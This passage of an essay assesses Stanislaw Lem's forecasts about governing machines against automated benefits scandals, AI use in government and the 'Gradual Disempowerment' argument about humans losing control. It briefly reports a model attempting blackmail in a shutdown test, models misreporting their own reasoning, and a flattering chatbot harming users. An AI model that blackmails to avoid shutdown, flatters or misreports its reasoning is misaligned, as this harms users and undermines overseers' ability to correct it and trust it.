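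By 31 December 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who had applied as victims, and had paid them about €40,400 each on average, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The newspaper NRC claimed in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The responsible state secretary rejects this claim in the ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), because the records NRC relied on show only that the tax office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. She also refuses to reassess everyone, so a more exact number is unlikely to be established. Such a number would not measure the harm done by the algorithm anyway. Amnesty International calls the risk model a small but important part of the scandal, and many families suffered from the repayment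 rules regardless of what had first drawn attention to them.

About 14,740 recognised parents, a third of the total, had failed a quick first check and were recognised only after a full assessment, in which staff had more time and information and heard the parent's own account. Even if some of those decisions were too generous, reviewers under these conditions changed far more results than the Polish clerks did.

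The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) blamed all three branches of government. Members of parliament had passed badly designed laws and demanded tougher action against fraud. Officials had acted unlawfully, and the administrative courts had known about the devastating results and failed to protect people. Amnesty International adds that four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. The scandal brought down the cabinet in January 2021, but the inquiry concluded three years later that the same thing could happen again.

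### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan went further in October 2013, when its unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud and impose penalties without human involvement. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which a federal appeals court considered in 2019, said that MiDAS spread a claimant's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. It then sent an online questionnaire to anyone whose figures did not match. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, perhaps because they no longer checked their online account, MiDAS recorded fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could turn into a debt of $5,000 before interest. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

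WCMU's *State Supreme Court to hear case involving thousands of Michigan residents* (2018) reports that as many as 40,000 people may have been falsely accused, and that an internal review found 93 percent of the program's accusations to be wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 47.5 percent of the cases reviewed that year were reversed. The first percentage covers decisions the computer made alone, while the second covers about 28,000 cases in which, according to press reports at the time, an employee had also played some part. If the groups were otherwise similar, involving an employee cut the error rate roughly in half, but nearly one in two accusations was still wrong.

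The agency could stop MiDAS at any time and ended automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. It made the change binding in an agreement with people who had sued it in federal court (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*). In a separate case before the Michigan Court of Appeals (2019), claimants alleged that the state had seized their property without due process of law. About 3,000 people eventually shared $20 million, on average less than $7,000 each, more than eight years after the agency switched off the automatic decisions (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

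### Three kinds of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the American researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. Its owner may keep it secret. The people it affects may lack the expertise to read it, even if it is public. Or it may be too complex even for experts to follow, because it combines a very large number of learned quantities in ways that do not match human reasoning.

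Lem's argument about regulators is mainly about complexity, but complexity explains little of the harm in these cases. Robodebt rested on a simple division by 26, and a lawyer could have seen that the result proved nothing about any particular fortnight. The Dutch model is the strongest candidate for harm caused by complexity because it learned, but its designers had chosen citizenship as an input, and the €3,000 rule and the demand for full repayment were as simple as Robodebt's arithmetic. Officials did not know why a file had a high score because nobody had shown them the inputs, which is a problem of secrecy rather than complexity. In Michigan, the political news service Gongwer complained that the state had never really explained what went wrong, so the public could not tell whether the software had malfunctioned or people had given it the wrong settings.

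The secrecy was harder to overcome because the people affected lacked expertise. An unemployed person with an unexplained debt had to work out which figure was wrong, find a document to disprove it and argue the case against a government department, usually without a lawyer. Lem foresaw rule by hidden measures, but he expected a machine to tend towards secrecy because publicity interferes with regulation. The secrecy in these cases had more ordinary causes. The Dutch authorities often didn't answer parents who asked what was missing from their file, and the fraud programmes brought in money.

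Opening a system to the public is therefore a sensible demand, but it would not have been enough to stop Robodebt. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, argue that publishing code does not guarantee that people will understand it, and that people can understand a system politically without seeing its code. Ride-hailing drivers, for example, have learned to exploit Uber's surge pricing without access to the algorithm. Robodebt supports both points. Tribunal members and community lawyers identified the flaw from the scheme's results, and the public knew about it for almost three years before the government gave in. By then the critics lacked only the power to make ministers act on what they knew.

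### AI in government in 2025 and 2026

Governments have since announced more ambitious uses of AI, though they often overstate the systems' authority. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement, the state's purchase of goods and services. Diella had started that year as a chatbot that helped people get documents from a government website. Rama promised that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and free them of corruption. But the presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister.

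Even if Diella scored every bid, someone would have to decide how much each criterion counts. Suppose one firm scores 90 for price and 60 for experience, and its rival scores 70 and 90. If price counts for 70 percent of the total, the first firm wins 81 to 76. If the two criteria count equally, the rival wins 80 to 75. A minister who wanted to favour a friend could adjust the weights without touching the machine. Publishing the weights before the bids arrived would prevent much of this, whether an AI or a spreadsheet did the scoring.

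Other governments have started to use language models to write or review rules. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to draft laws and suggest amendments to existing ones, and expected to legislate 70 percent faster. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* described an American tool meant to search about 200,000 federal regulations and help abolish half of them. If the tool misread 1 percent of the rules, officials would have 2,000 mistakes to find. *ProPublica* reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation intended to draft regulations with Google's Gemini models, and that its chief lawyer wanted rules that were "good enough" rather than perfect.

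None of these models can make law. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, and a court can strike the rule down. But a model's draft still influences the result. Officials who receive an 80-page draft will probably argue more about what it says than about the exceptions it leaves out, and the public can comment only on what it notices.

A simple fault in a modern model's setup can do harm. In 2025, an engineer in the Trump administration's cost-cutting team wrote a program that used a language model to judge which Department of Veterans Affairs contracts the government could cancel. *ProPublica* obtained the code and found that the program gave the model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. The program also got the values of some contracts wildly wrong. Officials reviewed the list before cancelling anything, and the engineer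 acknowledged mistakes. The model's inner workings were complex, but reporters could find the main fault by reading the instructions.

In January 2026, Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. A qualified clinician must make any decision to refuse payment, but the companies earn a share of the money the programme saves, an incentive similar to the one the Dutch tax authorities had. Whether the clinicians have real authority will depend on how much time they have for each case and what happens to a company whose clinicians often approve treatment against the software's advice.

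In all these cases people keep formal authority, as they did in the Dutch tax office, and nobody has appointed anything like Lem's economic ruler. According to a newer argument, control could be transferred without such a ruler.

### Why states need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people reasonably well, though far from perfectly. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never had to live without it.

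"Gradual Disempowerment" examines the state along with the economy and culture. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, while states that live off oil revenue can often ignore their citizens. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot, and officials, who have some discretion in applying harsh laws. If AI systems did this work and the companies that ran them paid most of the taxes, a government would lose less by neglecting everyone else.

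A rough calculation shows how much bargaining power workers could lose. Suppose a state collects 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from people's work. If half of all workers went on strike for a year, the state would lose 40 billion. If people's work brought in only 10 billion and AI companies paid the rest, the same strike would cost the state 5 billion. The strikers would have the same legal rights in both cases, but the government could hold out much longer in the second.

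The economy could change in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. Firms that replace workers with cheaper AI gain an advantage, so their competitors have to follow. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might still grow richer for a time through shares or public payments while losing influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

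Lem's tale of the citizens who became discs begins with a similar problem, when machines replace the workers and nobody can buy the goods that pile up. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which this would not need to happen, because AI systems would command a growing share of resources and much of production could serve those systems. Lem's owners at least had a reason to look for a solution, because they could not sell anything.

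### Competing regulators without a ruler

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes an argument close to the earlier part of Lem's, in which self-regulating firms compete and harm people without intending to. Both describe damage that requires neither a tyrant nor a rebellious machine. In the paper, as in the steel mill example, every system can do what its owner asked while the overall result moves away from what people want.

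Lem treats the dismissal of the mill's workers as a moral decision made by a machine, and asks who should have made it. For Kulveit and colleagues, what matters is the cumulative effect of many such dismissals. Each dismissed worker has less to spend, pays less tax and can no longer exert pressure by striking. The result would be the same if human managers made every one of these decisions for understandable reasons. Opacity makes the process harder to supervise but does not cause it, so better interpretability would help much less than it would with Lem's economic ruler.

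Lem's competing regulators also create a demand for a higher machine to restrain them, which leads him to the economic ruler. Kulveit and colleagues expect no such final stage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. The lack of such an event makes opposition harder to organise, because people could campaign against appointing a machine to run the economy much more easily than against ten thousand separate software purchases.

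### Objections to the argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on healthy institutions to correct the others moves the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, people who used to support the state through taxes would depend on it for their living. The government would gain power over them as they lost power over it. Kulveit and colleagues add that influence between institutions can run in either direction. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape policy and public attitudes. Redistribution is therefore risky, but doing nothing would leave people with neither the income nor the influence.

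A state's need for its citizens may also matter less than the theory assumes. Many democracies treat pensioners well although they no longer work, and Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth. These examples are only partly reassuring, because pensioners vote and have working relatives, and Norwegians still pay taxes and staff their own police. Norway was also a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when the state comes to depend less on its citizens.

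The three benefits scandals are mixed evidence for the theory. In the Netherlands, human officials, judges and members of parliament took part at every stage, so human participation did not guarantee decent treatment. The victims were mostly people with little economic power, as the theory would predict, but this is weak evidence because a benefits office mainly affects people who claim benefits, and they tend to have little economic power.

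Comparative advantage does not guarantee people a living wage, though economists might cite it to argue that people will always find some work. Under this principle, even someone who is worse at everything can gain by specialising in what they do least badly. But if a machine can do a day's work for $5, no employer who can use the machine will pay a person much more than $5 for the same work. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, as automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete. The model assumes that machines eventually take over every task, which is the point in dispute.

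Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have usually fought over new technologies. They respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing control could likewise produce mass movements long before AI systems could run a state. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", and thinks the most serious disruption may come from it as well as from the technology itself.

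Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that firms and states that hold back will lose to those that do not, and that a government with AI surveillance could predict and suppress protests. Jedlička is right that they give opposition too small a role. His mechanisms make more futures possible, but he does not show that the opposition would win, or that it would choose good policies if it did.

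Much depends on whether correction comes quickly enough. Robodebt continued for about three years after heavy public criticism began, and the Dutch cabinet fell about three years after its scandal became public. If people became economically unnecessary over thirty years, there would be time for roughly ten corrections of that length, but only two if it took six years. The later corrections would be harder, because the courts, newspapers and voters who forced the earlier ones would have lost influence.

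Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the change as it happens, for example by recording AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and by counting the major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. Governments could do the same for their own decisions by publishing how often appeals succeed and how often officials change what a system proposes. Figures of the second kind showed how rarely the Polish clerks overrode their computer.

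## How Lem's forecasts have been judged

Many readers praise Lem as a prophet of technology, but few mention his case against government by machines. *New Scientist*, in a review quoted on Lem's official website, calls it amazing how much he got right and lists artificial intelligence, search engines, bionics, virtual reality, the technological singularity and nanotechnology, none of which concerns who should govern. An important early reviewer connected the book with power but took Lem for an enthusiast of technical solutions.

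### Kołakowski and the charge of technocracy

The Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski (1927–2009) reviewed the book in the literary monthly *Twórczość* in November 1964. He said he could not evaluate it properly because Lem had mixed information with fantasy until the fantasies sounded like plans for a new bridge over the Vistula. He joked that people in Poland dreamed of telephones that could connect Warsaw with its suburbs without interruption.

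Kołakowski's serious complaint was that Lem was a "brilliant ideologist of scientist technocracy", convinced that every real human problem has a technological solution. Majewski finds the review ambivalent rather than hostile, and thinks its tone was mostly a response to Lem's treatment of religion. Lem claims that no religion can do anything for humanity because religion is not empirical knowledge, and Majewski agrees that this part of the book is technocratic. Kolwas (2010), in *Kołakowski i Lem*, describes how Kołakowski was coming to believe that people cannot avoid certain questions that science cannot answer, so he was bound to dislike this part.

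The technocrat label fits Lem's pages on government badly. A technocrat in Kołakowski's sense would respond to a harmful regulator by designing a better one. Lem considers several such repairs and still concludes that people should not hand over their decisions. The literary scholar Mariusz Leś (2015), in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie*, calls Kołakowski short-sighted for this reason.

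Lem answered his critics in 1965 in the journal *Studia Filozoficzne*. He compared himself to a person in a dinghy in the middle of the sea who makes the best use of oars and sail because the journey will otherwise end badly, not out of enthusiasm for sailing. In the same exchange, the philosopher Wacław Mejbaum attacked the idea of the black box. Lem was astonished and called this an almost frontal attack on contemporary cybernetics. Unlike most later critics, Mejbaum had at least challenged a premise on which the argument about ruling machines depends.

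### Lem's own retrospectives

Lem removed the book's opening chapter after the first edition and added an afterword, "Twenty Years Later", to the fourth, in 1984. The English translation includes neither, so English readers know his judgement of his own forecasts mainly from "Thirty Years Later", an essay he published in the magazine *Wiedza i Życie* in 1991.

By then virtual reality was in the news, and Lem argued that he had described it in 1964 as phantomatics. About half of the essay is excerpts from *Summa*. Electronic Book Review finds the case convincing, and Yee (1998), in *A Stanislaw Lem Reader*, likewise describes the essay as a look back at his predictions about virtual reality. The essay was also a retort to Kołakowski, who had dismissed phantomatics as a fairy tale. Kołakowski replied that he had thought his review more praise than criticism, and that the art of vanity lies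 in not showing it.

Lem later admitted that enthusiastic press reports had carried him away. He wrote that existing virtual reality was to phantomatics as a steam-driven three-wheeler of 1769 was to a new Mercedes. Brown quotes another passage of the 1991 essay, in which Lem admits that he had not been entirely sure what he was trying to accomplish in *Summa*.

"Thirty Years Later" is weak evidence about Lem's foresight in general, because he chose which forecast to check after hearing that it was coming true. His success with phantomatics is also little reason to trust his forecast about the economic ruler, since a writer can foresee a new kind of display without understanding how institutions fail.

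### Critics who pass over the pages on government

According to Bogna Konior's *Existential Technologies*, the biophysicist Peter Butko, writing in 2006, ranked the book with Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), and credited Lem with the first comprehensive treatment of some of their themes. Those books are about evolution and minds, so the comparison supports Lem's idea that a process without understanding can produce complicated things, but it has no bearing on whether such things should govern.

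The 2013 English translation of *Summa* prompted a group of articles in the journal *Science Fiction Studies*, which Leś discusses. Istvan Csicsery-Ronay traces Lem's outlook to idealised eighteenth- and nineteenth-century pictures of science and says that Lem did not carefully read the positions he criticised. Csicsery-Ronay also sees no sharp boundary between *Summa* and the essay-like fiction of *His Master's Voice* and "Golem XIV". If he is right, the military computers that lose interest in their orders belong to the same line of thought as the economic ruler. But they illustrate a different failure, because Golem, unlike the economic ruler, refuses to do the job it was built for.

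Leś distrusts the popular claim that *Summa* is more relevant now than in the 1960s. He calls this enthusiasm "retrofuturist", meaning that readers enjoy remembering that somebody anticipated the present. He also points out that other writers had similar ideas. Stanley Weinbaum published a story about artificial experience in 1935, and Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3*, about a simulated world, came out in the same year as *Summa*.

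Like others before him, Leś adds that Lem left out politics and the economic conditions of technological change. This is too sweeping, since Lem discusses bankruptcies, wages and a panel that blocks free health care, and in a footnote Leś himself quotes Lem's rejection of rule by machines. Still, Lem says little about who would install the economic ruler, who would profit from it and how they would win the public over, all of which anyone trying to prevent such a machine would need to know.

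### Morozov and Konior

The writer Evgeny Morozov drew directly on Lem's pages on government in his essay *The Rise of Data and the Death of Politics*, which the *Guardian* published in 2014. The essay criticized "algorithmic regulation", the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly's term for government that sets a goal, measures results continuously and adjusts its rules to fit. Morozov objected that such a system manages effects without addressing causes, and that it treats the goal as settled although much of politics is argument about goals. He cited Lem's warning that a society cannot hand over the burden of deciding its own fate to a cybernetic regulator.

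Morozov borrowed the part of Lem's case that depends least on engineering, since the objection applies even to a system everyone understands. He called the passage a critique of cybernetics, which is only partly right, because Lem had used cybernetics to reach that critique.

Konior is more interested in opacity, and concentrates on Lem's "gnostic machine", which would produce scientific theories with more variables than existing methods can handle, perhaps as equations that no human could use. She thinks that deep learning has already produced such machines, and gives the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The comparison is good insofar as people use AlphaFold's results without an explanation of them. But she calls these networks "noninterpretable", which is too strong, because researchers can now partly interpret them.

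Konior discusses government in only one clause, where she explains cryptocracy as leaving too much responsibility to machines but omits the secrecy. She also quotes Lem's comparison of impersonal regulators to the cave of Polyphemus, the Cyclops in the *Odyssey* who cries out that "Nobody" is hurting him, because Odysseus gave that as his name. Lem adds that this time Nobody is approaching people for their own good. Konior applies the image to machines that arrange love and reproduction.

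Majewski quotes more of the passage, which goes on to describe a regulator that only gives advice. People are free to reject the advice, but each time they do, they find that the machine's choice would have turned out better. After several painful lessons, they obey like a well-behaved child. Majewski compares this to the kind of power that interested the French philosopher Michel Foucault, which no particular person holds.

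This passage deserves more attention than Lem's celebrated ones about virtual reality. It reveals a weakness in his own proposal that machines should advise while people decide, and it makes a forecast about behaviour that psychologists have since been able to test. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people do slightly worse than Lem expected, often following bad advice as well as good.

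### The claims one by one

Six of Lem's claims matter most to the argument about opaque and governing machines.

| Lem's claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can build capable machines without understanding them | Borne out | Nobody chooses a language model's weights by hand, and researchers can explain only some of its answers |
| Machines can learn from their errors | Borne out | Training changes a network's weights to reduce its errors |
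| A black box has no algorithm, because it may act differently when the same situation returns | Mistaken | Engineers can restore a network to an earlier state and repeat its behaviour exactly |
| People cannot question such a machine about its decisions and expect an answer | Undecided | Models answer readily, but what they say about their own reasoning may be false |
| Thinking machines will not revolt | Undecided | No machine has made war on humanity, but a model attempted blackmail in a test that threatened it with shutdown |
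| A machine could regulate the economy of a whole country | Never tried | Chile's Cybersyn could only raise alarms, and people made the decisions |

Lem's score depends heavily on how a critic reads the three claims in the middle. A generous reader can argue that a machine that is still learning does act differently the second time, that an unreliable answer may be no better than none, and that "revolt" may mean only the war against humanity familiar from old stories. That reader can say Lem was right about all five claims that anyone has been able to test. A strict reader, judging the same machines, can reduce the count to two.

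Lem's claim about revolt is especially hard to judge. On the page where he rules out a revolt, he also expects "surprises, problems, and dangers that we cannot even imagine today" (quoted in Brown), and almost any accident with a machine would fit that description.

The two successes concern engineering. They make a machine that runs the economy easier to imagine, but they do not show that it would cause the harms Lem described. Showing that would require building such a machine, or at least running something similar on a smaller scale. The closest evidence so far is that systems trained on a narrow measure of success, such as OpenAI's flattering chatbot, have harmed people without anyone intending it.

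### Judging a forecast after the event

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated a form of this hindsight bias in 1975. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as his meeting Mao Zedong. After the visits, they asked the students to recall their estimates. If students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

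A reader of *Summa* in 2026 is in a similar position, and the reception of one chapter shows that judgments of Lem depend on when they are made. Majewski judges that "Intelectronics", which contains the argument about regulators, has aged worst of all, because computers developed in a completely different direction. His book first appeared in Polish in 2007, when few researchers worked on neural networks. Brown, writing in 2026, finds the same chapter's remarks on perceptrons astounding. The chapter could look obsolete again if engineers moved to another method.

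The number of ideas in the book also matters. Suppose a writer offers 100 loosely worded possibilities, each with a 10 percent chance of resembling something that appears within sixty years. On average, ten will match something, and the chance of at least five matches is about 98 percent. A critic who lists only the matches will make the writer seem prophetic. A fair critic would list all the claims, including the dull ones, before looking for evidence, and would count the failures too.

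Forecasts with a date are easier to judge. Lem predicted a million scientific journals by 2000, a forecast few of his admirers mention. The publishing analyst Michael Mabe counted fewer than 15,000 active refereed journals in 2001. Lem was counting more loosely, but his figure was still far too high.

Lem had a reasonable defence against having his forecasts marked right or wrong. He compared *Summa* to a climber's guide to the Alps, whose author does not claim that every climber must reach every peak, and said that he had written about what could happen, not what would. This defence excuses him for possibilities that never came true, but it also means that he cannot claim a successful prediction whenever one does.

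It is fairer to judge a thought experiment by whether each step could occur and whether the conclusion follows. The tooth-decay drug example meets the first condition fairly well, because a regulator could find a useful correlation without information about its cause. Its value as a warning does not depend on whether Lem was right about the technologies in the book.

### What Lem borrowed and what he added

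The writer Marek Oramus told Culture.pl that Lem wrote *Summa* practically without Western material and had to invent everything himself, which made him original. This may be true of Western futurology and science fiction, but not of cybernetics. Majewski quotes Lem's recollection of reading Wiener's *Cybernetics* with a dictionary, "almost like Champollion deciphering the hieroglyphs". Lem got the book through a seminar in Kraków whose organiser, Mieczysław Choynowski, had written to institutions in Canada and the United States asking for books. Konior adds that Lem's Russian translators later helped him get access to disputed works on cybernetics, after the Soviet authorities had stopped condemning the subject.

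Lem shared with Wiener the idea that a learning machine may not decide as its makers would. He took the intelligence amplifier and the black box from Ashby, and found the idea of a factory with a brain in Beer's work. Even the idea of an economy run by a machine no one understands had already appeared in a 1950 story by Asimov.

Lem sometimes claimed priority too readily. Leś recalls Lem complaining that *Darwin Among the Machines*, by the historian George Dyson, had come out thirty years after his own work. But Dyson was developing ideas from an 1863 essay by the English novelist Samuel Butler, published a century before *Summa*.

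Lem's contribution was to consider how regulators used in society would affect one another and the people around them. Wiener, Ashby and Beer do not seem to have described a failure like the one with the tooth-decay drug, in which the harm goes unnoticed even though the machine does not deceive anyone and its supervisors are conscientious.
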